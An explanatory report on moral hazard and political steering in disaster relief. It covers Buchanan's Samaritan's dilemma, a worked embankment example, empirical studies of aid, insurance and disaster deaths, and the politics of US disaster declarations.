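# Moral hazard and political manipulation in international emergency assistance

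## Why promised rescue can weaken prevention: the Samaritan's dilemma

International emergency assistance is the help that governments, international organisations and charities give to a country facing a disaster too large for it to handle alone. It includes food and shelter after an earthquake, loans from the International Monetary Fund to a government that can no longer pay its foreign debts, and specialists and equipment after an accident at a nuclear power station. Some of this help rests on treaties and standing funds and some only on custom, but governments can usually expect much of it to come. No such standing arrangement yet exists for serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone designing one would have to consider that expecting help may change how people behave, a problem economists have studied in other settings for half a century.

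Critics of emergency assistance often conflate three failures. Weaker prevention means that a government counting on rescue spends less on flood defences, bank supervision or reactor safety. Inflated or strategic claims are those in which a government or an agency overstates the damage, or shapes its request, to get more help than the emergency warrants. Political steering means that a donor allocates help to serve its own political interest, for example by giving more to an ally with a modest flood than to a rival with a severe one.

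Suppose a river floods a province. If the prospect of foreign relief weakened prevention, it did so years earlier, when the government put off repairing the embankments because it expected help. Officials inflate the losses in the week after the flood, when they know of 120,000 homeless people but report 200,000. Steering occurs in the donors' capitals, where governments direct aid to countries they favour. Neglecting prevention and exaggerating losses can each occur without the other. To show that relief weakened prevention, a researcher has to estimate what the government would have built had it expected no relief. Researchers can detect exaggerated claims through an independent count, and steering by comparing aid after similar disasters in countries that the donor favours and countries that it does not.

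A 1991 essay on food stamps, the US programme of food aid for poor households, drew part of this distinction. Published by FEE, an American free-market organisation, it argued that offering aid changes how recipients behave and so increases the need for aid. It argued separately that a means test gives applicants a reason to under-report their income. The essay is polemical, but it is right to separate the two effects, because a household can hide earnings without working less.

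### Moral hazard without a contract

Economists call it moral hazard when someone takes less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance. A shopkeeper with full fire insurance has less reason to pay for sprinklers. He need not be dishonest, since the sprinklers are worth less to him once he is insured. Insurers respond by charging more for risky premises, making the customer pay the first part of any loss, and sending inspectors.

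Charity hazard is moral hazard that comes from expecting relief or a bailout, without any insurance contract. A flooded province that receives aid has paid no premium, agreed to no inspection and signed no policy limiting what it may receive. Donors therefore lack an insurer's usual tools, although the province has much the same incentive as a policyholder to take less care. When expected relief reduces prevention or insurance, the effect is called crowding out.

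To make up for the missing contract, a donor might announce limits in advance, such as a cap on aid or no aid for governments that ignored the building code. The donor then faces a commitment problem, because once disaster strikes it will prefer to break those limits. By then the neglect is in the past and the media are showing the victims. A government that foresees this will discount the announcement.

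### Buchanan's active Samaritan

The economist James Buchanan combined these ideas in his 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, named after the biblical parable of the traveller who helps a wounded stranger. In his model, a Samaritan decides whether to give and a recipient decides whether to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* gives Buchanan's rankings of the four possible outcomes in what he called the active version of the game, where the Samaritan has already expressed a wish to help. In each cell, the Samaritan's rank comes first and the recipient's second, and 4 is the best outcome.

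| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan gives | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan withholds | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan prefers giving to refusing however much the recipient works, since giving ranks 4 against 2 in the left column and 3 against 1 in the right. The recipient prefers to work less if he receives the gift (4 against 3) and more if he is refused (2 against 1). They therefore end in the top right cell, where the Samaritan gives and the recipient works less. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. The Samaritan would have preferred the top left cell, with the same gift and more work.

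Sescon also has the players move in turn and finds the same outcome in either order. The recipient makes less effort if the Samaritan gives first, and the Samaritan still gives if the recipient moves first and makes less effort.

If the Samaritan could bind herself to give only when the recipient works, he would work, because he would get 3 from working and only 1 from slacking. The commitment problem is that once he has slackened, she ranks giving at 3 and withholding at 1, so she gives, and he knows in advance that she will.

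Buchanan's answer was what he called strategic courage. The Samaritan helps only once the recipient begins to work, even though withholding help until then distresses her. In a 2021 essay on the economics website ProMarket, the economist Alain Marciano describes two routes to such courage in Buchanan's thought. A Samaritan may weigh her present distress against the later benefit of a recipient who looks after himself. Or she may follow an ethic of personal responsibility and help only those who make an effort, because she thinks it right, whatever the consequences for her. Buchanan doubted that modern people would take either route because he thought them "soft" and too used to comparing short-run gains and losses.

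Two cautions apply when using Buchanan's model for earthquakes instead of welfare. The numbers in the table only rank the outcomes, so a donor cannot use them to decide how long to withhold aid or whether doing so is worthwhile. Buchanan's recipient is also one person, who both chooses how hard to work and goes hungry if help stops. In a disaster, ministers choose the level of prevention, but villagers go without water if aid is withheld. A donor who showed strategic courage would make villagers suffer in order to change how ministers behave, so donors have a good reason to give in that has little to do with weak character.

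Buchanan's argument about work extends easily to prevention. The economics website Econlib applies it to bailouts, saying that people who expect rescue when risky decisions go wrong are likely to take fewer precautions. If the recipient's choices in Buchanan's game are changed to "prevent more" and "prevent less", the game describes a government and its donors.

### The passive Samaritan and the order of moves

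In Buchanan's second version, the Samaritan is passive. She has announced nothing and would rather keep her money if the recipient can manage, so she gives only when he does not work. Sescon says that the recipient acts to provoke the gift, and that the Samaritan is in much the same position as someone facing a ransom demand, because her conscience will trouble her if she lets him be ruined. The following ranks fit the replies that Sescon attributes to the two players.

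| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan gives | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Samaritan withholds | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan's best choice now depends on what the recipient does. If he works, she does better by withholding aid (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if he does not, she does better by giving it (2 rather than 1). The recipient still does better by working if she withholds aid and by not working if she gives it. There are therefore two stable outcomes: she withholds aid and he works, or she gives aid and he does not work. She prefers the first and he prefers the second, and whoever moves first can secure the outcome he or she prefers. If she irreversibly commits to withholding aid, his best response is to work, but if he has already visibly done nothing, her best response is to give.

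Dijkstra (2002), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, models this passive version with continuous amounts instead of yes-or-no choices. The Samaritan cares about her own payoff and the recipient's. She gives him a sum y, which costs her y. His payoff, U, depends on the gift and on his effort, x. For any gift, his best level of effort is the one at which the value of a little more income equals the value of the leisure he would give up to earn it. The more he has already earned, the less an extra unit of money is worth to him.

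If the Samaritan fixes y first, the recipient picks the effort that suits him best given that gift. She would have picked the same effort for him, since his work affects nobody else, and so she reaches what economists call her first best, the outcome she would choose if she controlled both decisions. If he moves first, he takes into account that his effort will change her gift. His payoff from a little more effort is then

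∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y) × (dy/dx).

The left-hand term is the direct benefit of the effort. The right-hand term is the change in the gift multiplied by the value of money to the recipient. Dijkstra shows that dy/dx is negative at the relevant point, because the harder the recipient works, the less needy he is and the less the Samaritan gives. He therefore stops while more effort would still be worthwhile. The Samaritan cannot reach her first best when she moves last.

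A government builds an embankment, or fails to, years before a flood, and donors decide on emergency assistance afterwards. Announcing limits on that assistance in advance reverses the order only if donors cannot revise the limits later.

The economist Gary Becker's rotten kid theorem supports the opposite advice. It holds that a parent does best by moving last, because a selfish child who can still hope for a reward will act for the good of the whole family. Dijkstra reconciles the two views. Moving last works when the selfish party cannot change how much it costs the giver to improve that party's welfare. When a parent simply hands over money, for example, giving the child a dollar always costs the parent a dollar. A government that neglects its embankments does change this cost, because each dollar of relief then does more good. Buchanan's advice therefore seems to apply to disaster relief.

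Dijkstra's conditions also imply that firm commitment has limits. A giver who moves first reaches her first best only if the recipient's action has no effect, at the margin, on anyone else. A weak embankment on an inland river may nearly meet this condition, but a badly run reactor close to a border does not. A government that counts only its own losses will spend too little on reactor safety, even if donors' limits are perfectly credible or donors promise nothing.

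### Insurance in place of charity

Donors who cannot refuse to help after a disaster can try to change what happens before it. Coate (1995), in *Altruism, the Samaritan's Dilemma, and Government Transfer Policy*, uses this idea to argue for public insurance. In his model, poor people are risk-averse and face a possible loss, and the government makes transfers on behalf of rich people who care about the poor. If it gives unconditional cash, the poor may spend it on things other than insurance and rely on private charity if they suffer a loss. Coate shows that this reliance is inefficient and that the government can avoid it by providing insurance directly instead of cash.

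In Coate's argument, the rich remain as willing to help as before, and everyone knows it. But insurance that the government has already bought cannot be converted to another use before a loss occurs, and its payout leaves less distress for charity to relieve. Coate's reasoning concerns households within one country, whose government can tax the rich. No such government exists between states, so donors would have to agree among themselves on who pays the premium.

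Helpers can also set the rules. *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, a study of poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s, finds that an association's private constitution contained rules that could lessen the dilemma.

### Whether altruism alone produces the dilemma

Most later writers assumed that Buchanan's Samaritan is an altruist who gives because she cares how the recipient fares. Dughera and Marciano (2023), in *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma*, point out that Buchanan assumed nothing about her motives. They find that adding altruism to his model does not by itself explain the dilemma. They also have to include the displeasure she feels at helping someone who does not reciprocate.

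The table for the active Samaritan shows why. In the top row, where she gives either way, the recipient is better off when he works less, at 4 against 3. Someone who cared only about his welfare and her own outlay should therefore like the top right cell at least as well as the top left, but Buchanan's Samaritan likes it less. Dijkstra had made the same point in 2002: the active Samaritan's payoff must depend directly on what the recipient does, since she wants him to work when he would rather stay in bed. Marciano, in ProMarket, similarly reads Buchanan as valuing charity only as a way to change the recipient's conduct. A Samaritan who took enough pleasure in giving would face no dilemma, although the lopsided arrangement that troubled Buchanan would remain.

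Dughera and Marciano also find that the dilemma is evolutionarily stable, meaning roughly that in a population where successful behaviour spreads, a few people who act differently will not dislodge it. They also find that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show strategic courage. If that carries over to international relief, the more an organisation cares about victims, the less governments will believe its threats to stay away. But Dughera (2020), in *Altruism, predation and the Samaritan's dilemma*, analyses a simple cooperation game in which one-sided altruism can sometimes make someone better off and nobody worse off.

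The dispute matters less for emergency assistance than it first appears to, because whether promised help wastes resources depends on costs and probabilities, not on how the donor feels. A donor that feels no resentment when an embankment was never built has no dilemma in Buchanan's sense, but a flood that the embankment could have stopped still does its damage.

### A worked example

Suppose a country faces a 30% chance of a flood that would cause $30 million in losses. A $4 million embankment would cut that chance to 10%, reducing the expected loss from $9 million to $3 million. A country that expects no outside help would build it, because its total expected cost, including the embankment, would fall from $9 million to $7 million.

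If donors cover half of any loss, a flood costs the country only 15, and the embankment lowers its expected loss from 4.5 to 1.5. The embankment would save the country 3 but cost it 4, so the country does not build it. The country then expects to lose 4.5 and the donors expect to pay 4.5, for a total of 9. The promise of relief has raised the joint cost by 2, even though the country acted sensibly in its own interest and the donors only meant to help.

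The general condition is that the country buys prevention when

(1 − share that donors cover) × (fall in probability) × (loss) ≥ cost of prevention.

With these figures, the left side is (1 − share) × 0.2 × 30, or 6 × (1 − share), which is at least 4 as long as donors cover no more than one third.

| Share that donors cover | What the embankment saves the country | Does the country buy it? | Country's expected cost | Donors' expected cost | Total |
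|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Yes | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| One quarter | 4.5 | Yes | 6.25 | 0.75 | 7 |
| One third | 4 | Just | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| One half | 3 | No | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Four fifths | 1.2 | No | 1.8 | 7.2 | 9 |

Relief covering up to a third of the loss does not reduce prevention, but a slightly larger share makes the embankment not worth building at all. The threshold depends on how much a measure reduces losses relative to its cost. A warning system that cost 1 and achieved the same reduction would still be worth buying with relief of up to five sixths of the loss, whereas a measure costing 5.5 would stop being worthwhile at little more than a twelfth. Charity hazard should therefore appear mainly in expensive measures with modest returns, and much less in cheap and obvious ones. A study that finds no effect on one kind of precaution does not rule out an effect on another.

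The government's decision depends on the share of the loss it expects donors to cover. If it thinks there is a 60% chance that donors will cover half the loss and a 40% chance that they will cover nothing, the expected share is 30%, and a government that decides by averages still builds. This is why some lenders and donors prefer to keep their intentions vague, though that policy has its own difficulties.

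The donors' column shows the commitment problem. Donors who could hold themselves to one third would expect to pay 1, because the country would build the embankment. Donors who end up paying half expect to pay 4.5, so they have good reason to announce the lower limit. After a flood, though, keeping to that limit means giving 10 when the need they see would lead them to give 15, and it is too late to influence whether the embankment was built.

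The other two failures, exaggerated losses and politically steered aid, also affect a government's incentive to invest in prevention. If donors cover half of reported losses, a government that reports a loss of 30 as 40 collects 20. It then bears a third of the real loss instead of half, so the embankment saves it only 2. Political steering makes the share that donors cover vary by country. If they cover half of an ally's losses and a tenth of a rival's, the ally stops building while the rival continues, so aid crowds out prevention mainly among donors' allies.

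### What lies outside the model

Charity hazard should be weaker when more of a disaster's harm is irreparable, as deaths are, provided that the people who decide on prevention give those deaths their full weight. Suppose that half of the loss of 30 is the value the government itself places on deaths, and that donors cover half of the rest. They then cover 7.5, a quarter of the whole, and the country builds after all.

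Donors can also fund prevention directly. In the example with half the loss covered, suppose donors offer 2 towards the embankment on condition that the country builds it. The country pays the other 2 and saves 3, so its expected cost falls from 4.5 to 3.5, as does the donors'. Any contribution between 1 and 3 leaves both sides better off, but the money has to be tied to the work, for the reason Coate gives. A government that received the 2 as cash would keep it and still not build.

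Sescon argues more generally that help produces the dilemma when it replaces the recipient's effort rather than making that effort more productive. In his example, a farm household working four hours a day receives food. If the food just covers its shortfall, the household keeps working four hours, but if there is more than enough, it may drop to two. A household with spare land that receives a tractor and training may instead work eight. Only two of the twelve combinations of strategies that Sescon maps out are Samaritan's dilemmas. In his data on Philippine households, gifts and remittances are associated with less work overall, but with more work among people who already work hard. Because Sescon studies work hours and not flood defences, his argument applies to disasters only by analogy. A cheque for ruined buildings resembles the surplus food, while a foreign rescue team that can operate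 only alongside trained local crews is more like the tractor, because it makes training those crews more worthwhile.

Buchanan's model has one Samaritan, but real emergencies draw many donors. If two donors each cap their promised aid at a quarter of the loss, both stay below the one-third threshold, yet together they cover half, and the country does not build the embankment. A donor that holds back aid therefore achieves little if another steps in. Donors may also wait for one another to pay, so that the country receives less than it expected. *Bureaucratic Altruism in International Transfers* applies the dilemma to the government and private organisations that deliver foreign assistance, on the view that altruism may have perverse effects when it passes through institutions. Relief staff seldom pay for the aid they distribute, and the FEE essay on food stamps claimed that administrators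 worried little about the taxpayers' side of the dilemma.

The model's largest omission is probably politics inside the receiving country. It treats a country as one decision-maker that bears its own losses. A president may lose little from a flood in a province that votes for his opponents, or from one likely to come after he has left office, while the embankment takes money from this year's budget. If he feels only half of the national loss, the embankment saves him 3 at a cost of 4, and he leaves it unbuilt even if no donor has promised aid. A government too poor to spend the 4 will also leave it unbuilt. In both cases an observer would see no embankment, then a flood, then a large relief operation, which is the same sequence charity hazard would produce.

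## Disaster relief and the neglect of prevention and insurance

To tell charity hazard from ordinary neglect, researchers have to compare governments or households that face similar dangers but expect different amounts of relief, and they can seldom observe those expectations. Relief also goes mostly to places where disasters are frequent and severe, so places that receive more relief differ in other ways too. Researchers have handled these problems better in studies of farms and households than in studies of whole countries, although the behaviour of governments matters more for international assistance.

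### Aid and disaster deaths across countries

Buchanan's model leaves out politics inside the receiving country. Cohen and Werker (2004) add it in *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration*, which they wrote after aid workers in Kenya and Uganda told them that relief sometimes gave officials reasons to behave badly. In their model, a government values the welfare of its people, its own political strength, and money for other purposes. It divides a fixed budget between prevention in each region and everything else before it knows whether a drought or an earthquake will come. A disaster weakens the region it strikes, so a government can gain from leaving a hostile region unprotected. Cohen and Werker cite the cyclone of November 1970, which killed 300,000 people in what was then East Pakistan. The central government sent one relief flight to Dhaka, while foreign donors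 sent more than 200.

Cohen and Werker then add foreign aid to their model. The government diverts a share z of the relief sent after a disaster, and each remaining dollar does as much good as 1 − c dollars of prevention. If c is 0.4 and z is 0.25, $100 of relief does as much good as $45 of prevention. Aid still leads the government to cut prevention, which they call the bailout effect. In the extreme case, which they call the racket effect, a government deliberately neglects a population in order to attract aid and steal it. The bailout effect should be weaker in pariah states, which cannot count on foreign help, and the racket effect should be weaker where donors deliver aid directly to the stricken area. Cohen and Werker illustrate these effects with cases but do not estimate their size.

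Raschky and Schwindt (2009), in *Aid, Natural Disasters and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, tried to measure how foreign aid affects disaster preparedness. They point out that it can do so in three ways. It may pay for roads and telephones that make warnings and evacuations easier. It may replace money the government would otherwise have spent on protection. It may also lead the government to expect relief after the next disaster, and only this third effect counts as charity hazard.

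Raschky and Schwindt had no direct measure of preparedness, so they used deaths. If two equally strong storms struck similar countries and one killed more people, they considered the country with more deaths less prepared. For disasters from 1980 to 2002, they related the deaths in each to the aid per head that the country had received the year before. They controlled for income, population, trade, geography and the country's general exposure to the hazard. They also controlled for the strength of the event, using wind speed for storms, months of unusually heavy rain for floods and the Richter scale for earthquakes. Each estimate in the table is roughly the percentage change in deaths associated with 1% more aid, with its standard error in brackets.

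| | Storms | Floods | Earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in the main estimate | 292 | 1,125 | 367 |
| Main estimate | 0.79 (0.35) | 0.10 (0.25) | −0.96 (0.75) |
| Estimate with instruments | 1.27 (0.62) | 0.42 (0.62) | 1.28 (1.82) |

On the main estimate, a country with 10% more aid would suffer about 8% more deaths from a storm of the same strength, with a 95% range of about 1% to 15%. The estimates for floods and earthquakes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the main estimate for earthquakes is negative.

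The estimates in the bottom row use instruments to account for something else that might drive both aid and deaths. An instrument is a factor that changes aid but has no other influence on deaths. Raschky and Schwindt used three: how often a country votes with the United States at the United Nations, its oil reserves and its gas production. The storm effect grew, and the other two effects remained unclear. Oil and gas are doubtful instruments, however, since a government with oil revenue can also afford more prevention.

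The storm result held when Raschky and Schwindt added measures of corruption, political stability and the rule of law. It disappeared when they added colonial history, and it was not significant for aid from any one of five large donors. They also modeled annual death tolls, estimating separately whether anyone died and how many did. More aid made it more likely that floods killed someone in a given year, but it lowered the total number of flood deaths. Some versions of this model did not produce a stable answer. About a third of the storms in the sample struck rich countries such as the United States, Australia and Japan, so the storm estimate rests partly on comparing donors with recipients. Adjusting for income may not remove all the differences between them.

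General aid is a weak stand-in for expected emergency relief. Raschky and Schwindt used it because no comprehensive record of disaster aid existed, and they assumed that governments used to receiving aid would also expect relief. Honduras gives the assumption some support. Its aid rose from $361 million in 1997 to $1.7 billion in 1999, after Hurricane Mitch, and later settled at $640 million, still well above the 1997 level. But the example also shows how the method can mislead, since a country repeatedly hit by deadly storms may have both more aid and more deaths without having neglected anything. A country with a large foreign-funded school programme would also appear to expect more relief than one that receives little regular aid but can rely on a powerful ally after an earthquake. Raschky and Schwindt acknowledge that they cannot separate the three effects, so their storm figure describes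 the overall effect of aid.

The effect appears for storms but not for earthquakes, which also fits charity hazard poorly. Expected relief should mainly displace expensive precautions, such as earthquake-resistant buildings. Storm warnings are cheap because international agencies often supply the forecasts and a government only has to pass them on. One possible reply is that poor countries would not pay for earthquake-resistant buildings even if they expected no help, so expecting relief would not change what they build.

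*Aid, catastrophes and the Samaritan's dilemma* (Raschky and Schwindt 2016), a later version of the 2009 paper, covers 5,089 disasters in 81 developing countries between 1979 and 2012. It leaves out rich countries, which removes the comparison between donors and recipients. Raschky and Schwindt conclude that past aid weakens the incentive to protect people and makes disasters more likely and more deadly. The effect appears stronger in poorer countries and in those with weaker political institutions. This is firmer support than the 2009 paper gave, but it still uses past aid as a proxy for expected relief. Disaster counts can also be distorted by how events are recorded. The database behind the 2009 paper lists an event if, among other grounds, the government called for international assistance. Under such a rule, recorded disasters would rise wherever governments had learned to ask for help,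 even if prevention stayed the same.

### Grants, loans and flood insurance in the United States

Insurance is easier to measure than preparedness. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) compared household purchases of flood insurance from 2000 to 2011 with grants from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and low-interest loans from the Small Business Administration. Charity hazard should be stronger for grants, because households don't have to repay them. *Bureaucracy and Political Bias* (Farkas and Kim, 2025) found that federal relief also depends partly on politics, and the flood insurance study used political differences to isolate changes in aid unrelated to flood damage.

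*Natural Disasters and Governmental Aid* (Andor, Osberghaus and Simora, 2017) describes a study in which disaster loans had no effect on insurance. Large grants reduced the amount of cover that households bought, while small ones seemed to increase it. The share of households with a policy did not change. In an earlier version of the study, which used data from Florida, average cover in a postal area fell by up to $6,000 for each extra $1,000 in the average grant there (Insurance Journal, 2015).

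That ratio is less alarming than it looks because the $6,000 is a reduction in the maximum payout, which costs a household money only if flood damage exceeds its remaining cover. A household that makes this reduction is still insured against most ordinary floods.

US relief can also increase insurance coverage, because people who accept federal disaster aid often have to buy flood insurance afterwards. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities* finds that flood insurance purchases rise by 7.2% in the year after a hurricane, and that the increase fades within three years. The availability of household grants raises the number of policies by 5%. The increase after a hurricane is only 1.5% when the policies that aid recipients had to buy are excluded.

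The same condition may explain a result that seems to contradict charity hazard. *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* reports that when a county received a federal payout, it had 5.2% more flood policies and 4.6% more insured value the next year. Such an increase suggests that attaching conditions to relief can be effective, but it reveals little about what households would do if relief came without conditions.

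### Crop insurance

Farming provides the strongest evidence, because bad harvests and bailouts are both frequent. American farmers can buy insurance against a poor crop, and the government pays roughly two-thirds of the premium. Congress still paid them extra disaster aid every year from 1990 to 2010, averaging $1.8 billion a year. In 1994 it tried to stop by putting this aid under ordinary spending limits and requiring farmers who received other support to take out basic insurance. It dropped the insurance requirement after one year and returned to emergency payments in 1998. This reversal is an example of the commitment problem, and it gave farmers good reason to expect more aid.

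*Does the Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* (Deryugina and Kirwan, 2016) examines how farmers respond to disaster aid. In a simple comparison, counties with more aid have slightly more insurance, the opposite of crowding out. But other factors could explain this. A dry winter can lead farmers to buy more insurance and also bring more aid after the harvest fails, and farmers who receive aid usually have to insure for the next year or two.

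To get round this, Deryugina and Kirwan looked for changes in aid unrelated to weather or farming, using the share of a county's voters who had backed a third-party candidate at the last presidential election. Such voters have weak ties to both main parties, so politicians have reason to court them, and disaster aid is one way to do so because most Americans favour helping farmers in bad years. Farm owners make up less than 4% of the average county's population, so a shift in the county's vote should have little direct connection with their insurance decisions. When the third-party share rose by one standard deviation, disaster payments rose by about a third. The table shows the main results as responses to a 10% rise in expected payments.

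| Outcome in the county | Change |
|---|---|
| Farmers' own spending on insurance | −2% |
| Total insured value | −1.9% |
| Acres insured | No detectable fall |
| Policies with the most generous cover (80–90%) | −12% |
| Policies with 70–75% cover | −4% |
| Policies with less cover | +2% |
| Spending on fertiliser | −1.2% |
| Spending on farm labour | −0.6% |
| Value of crops per acre | −0.3% |

Farmers kept their land insured but moved to cheaper plans. This made sense because disaster aid usually topped up an insurance payout to a combined 95% of the farmer's expected revenue. A farmer with a basic policy could collect both, and still had some protection if Congress approved no aid. Farmers also spent less on labour and fertiliser, which suggests that they took less care of their crops, though the effect is small.

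One weakness of the design is that economic distress may both drive voters to third parties and squeeze farmers' budgets, leading farmers to cut insurance for reasons unrelated to aid. Deryugina and Kirwan control for farm income, and their results barely change when they leave out counties where agriculture ever exceeds 5% of employment. Their dollar figures need more caution than their percentages. They report that farmers' insurance spending falls by about $25,000 per county for each 1% rise in expected aid, but a 0.2% drop from the average of $677,000 would be only about $1,350.

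### German homeowners and other surveys

A different test is possible in Germany, because flood insurance there is voluntary and governments often give flood aid only to uninsured households. Andor and his co-authors used surveys from 2012 and 2014, with 6,100 responses from homeowners whose homes had a basement or a ground floor. When asked who would help financially after a flood, 29% named public institutions or charities. The researchers combined the answers with official flood-risk maps.

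In flood-prone areas, homeowners who expected aid were 9.1 percentage points less likely to report having flood insurance, but there was no reliable link elsewhere. Homeowners who expected aid were also 4.7 points more likely to have taken at least one of six physical precautions, such as fitting valves that stop sewage from backing up into the house. This held in both safe and flood-prone areas. The aid rules may explain the difference, because homeowners may lose the right to aid if they buy insurance but not if they fit a valve.

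Andor and colleagues describe these results as correlations. People who worry about floods may both fit valves and pay attention to promises of aid. The insurance result also rests on few people, since only 7.5% of the sample lived in flood-prone areas. By the survey's averages, roughly 130 responses came from people who lived in these areas and expected aid. The answers about insurance are unreliable too. Almost 70% of respondents said they had flood cover, while the insurance industry put the figure for all German households at about 35%.

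Earlier studies have produced mixed results on whether aid discourages insurance and protection. Of the nine sets of results that Andor and colleagues list, four show less insurance or protection where people expect or receive more aid, three show more, and two show no effect. Browne and Hoyt, who introduced the term charity hazard in 2000, found more flood insurance in US states that received more federal aid. In a sample of 805 Gulf coast homeowners, Petrolia and colleagues found that those who thought they would qualify for help also had more flood insurance. They found no effect in a later study of wind insurance and storm-proofing on the same coast. Seifert and colleagues found no effect on how much 144 flooded German households said they would pay for insurance. Botzen and van den Bergh, however, found that Dutch homeowners were less willing to buy insurance when they could count on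 aid, and Raschky and colleagues found a similar effect among flood victims in Austria and Germany.

Three of the four negative results rely at least partly on what people said they would buy, while all three positive results concern what people had already bought or installed. This difference might mean that charity hazard exists mainly in answers to hypothetical questions, but the positive results could also arise because people who live near water are more likely both to insure and to receive aid. In addition, the law requires many American homeowners in flood zones to insure, so expecting relief can do little to reduce their coverage.

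*Disaster Aid, Insurance, and Fairness*, a recent German survey study by Garbarino, Möhrle and colleagues, reports that households have surprisingly low expectations of government flood aid and concludes that common worries about charity hazard may be overstated. Past aid can weaken precautions only among people who know about it and expect it to continue.

### Voters who reward relief but not prevention

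Governments may neglect prevention even when nobody has promised to rescue them. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared US presidential election returns with federal spending on disaster relief and on preparedness. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage, so a government that followed the votes would pass up very good investments. FEMA has advertised a lower return of $6 per dollar, as Magontier (2020) notes in *Does Media Coverage Affect Governments' Preparation for Natural Disasters?*

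Magontier suggests that local officials also neglect prevention because protective works such as flood walls can reveal the flood risk to house buyers. He studied applications to a federal programme that pays at least 75% of the cost of protective works after a disaster, and compared areas within the same county where local newspapers were more or less likely to cover a storm. Areas with one standard deviation more coverage had 54% more projects. Where coverage was low, local governments undertook none after a storm. The difference came mainly from visible works such as infrastructure, and less from measures such as buying up land. House sales also fell by almost 2% after storms that received more coverage, so local officials had some reason to fear publicity. Expected relief is unlikely to explain these differences, because neighbouring areas in one county have much the same prospect of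 federal help.

Voters' indifference to prevention and charity hazard can also reinforce each other. If foreign donors pay for relief, a government can take credit for delivering it without raising taxes, and it loses no votes for failing to build an embankment. Separating the two effects would require cases in which expected relief changed while voters' attitudes stayed the same. The cross-country studies do not isolate such cases, because the poor and weakly governed countries where Raschky and Schwindt find the strongest effect may neglect prevention for several reasons at once.

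The voter explanation has limits too. Healy and Malhotra studied one rich democracy. In Raschky and Schwindt's 2009 data, each additional point on a 21-point scale of democracy was associated with about 11% fewer storm deaths, which is difficult to reconcile with the view that elections do not improve safety. Voter behavior also cannot explain why American farmers chose cheaper insurance, since farmers make that decision themselves. The evidence for charity hazard is therefore much better for private insurance than for public works, where political neglect explains the same facts at least as well.

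### The size of the effect

Deryugina and Kirwan provide the most useful estimate of how disaster aid affects insurance. If their percentages held for large changes, doubling expected aid would reduce farmers' spending on insurance by about 13%. A 10% rise in aid would give the average county about $46,000 more a year but reduce insured value by about $340,000. Because insurers pay out roughly 7 cents a year for each dollar insured, farmers would lose about $24,000 in payouts, so about half of the additional aid would replace insurance money. The true share may be higher, because the generous plans that farmers give up pay out more often than basic ones.

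The German figures suggest a smaller effect on the total number of insured homes. The 29% who expect aid are 9.1 percentage points less likely to be insured, so even if that expectation causes the whole gap, it lowers the overall insurance rate in flood-prone areas by less than 3 points. German homeowners are about 17 points more likely to have flood insurance in states where it was once compulsory or included by default, so old habits seem to matter far more than expected aid.

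Disaster relief reduces insurance most among households and farmers who face a real risk and have a good deal of cover. Large grants reduce cover, but loans leave it unchanged. Relief has much less effect on physical precautions. Farmers cut back slightly on labour and fertiliser, while German homeowners who expected aid protected their houses more.

The effect is probably largest in countries where governments are poor and political institutions are weak. Its size there is unknown because none of these studies measures both how much a government spent on prevention and how much foreign relief it expected.

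## Presidential disaster declarations in the United States

Deryugina and Kirwan's study of crop insurance relied on vote-seeking, which is a form of political steering. Researchers can measure such steering more exactly within the United States than between countries, because the president decides every request under one law, usually after federal inspectors have estimated the damage.

### How a governor's request becomes a declaration

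The Stafford Act of 1988 lets the president release federal aid by declaring a major disaster. Federal, state and local staff first inspect the damage together. A governor who concludes that the state cannot cope alone has 30 days from the disaster to ask the president for a declaration. According to FEMA's *How a Disaster Gets Declared*, the governor must estimate the damage, report what the state is spending itself, confirm that its emergency plan is in operation, and promise to pay the state's share of the cost. The head of FEMA's regional office sends a recommendation to headquarters, which reviews it and forwards the request to the president. If the president refuses, the governor has 30 days to appeal.

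Most of the money goes to public assistance, which pays at least 75% of the cost of clearing debris and repairing public property such as roads and water systems. To judge whether a state needs this aid, FEMA divides the estimated cost by the state's population. The 1999 federal regulation, eCFR's *Factors considered when evaluating a Governor's request for a major disaster declaration*, sets a threshold of $1 per resident, adjusted each year for inflation, and a minimum of $1 million in damage. *A New Politics of Federal Disaster Declarations?* (Rumbach, 2026) puts the 2026 threshold at $1.94, so a state of 3 million people needs about $5.8 million in damage to meet it. *FEMA Tweaks Disaster Aid Math* (PolicyRisk, 2026) reports a rise to $2.01 from October 2026.

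FEMA also subtracts losses that insurance covered or should have covered, and it gives a state credit if a building code or similar measure reduced the damage. It may recommend aid when a disaster devastates a few counties but costs little per resident across the state. For aid to households, FEMA has no damage threshold and mainly weighs uninsured losses against the state's ability to raise money.

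The president can ignore all this advice. The Stafford Act even forbids him to refuse aid solely because of a formula based on income or population, according to a fact sheet from Rep. Babin's office.

### Swing states and congressional committees

Two economists made the best-known attempt to measure how far politics affects these decisions. Garrett and Sobel (2002), in *The Political Economy of FEMA Disaster Payments*, which a journal published in 2003, used data on all 50 states from 1991 to 1999. They scored each state's importance to a president as

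electoral votes × (1 − 4 × (X − 0.5)²),

where X is the share of presidential elections since 1956 that the Democrats had won there. A state with 20 electoral votes scores 20 if the parties split those elections evenly, but only 7.2 if one party won 90% of them. After adjusting for the number of disasters that insurers had recorded, each additional point went with 0.017 more declarations a year. A state scoring 20 could therefore expect about a third of a declaration more each year than a state scoring zero, when the average was 1.5.

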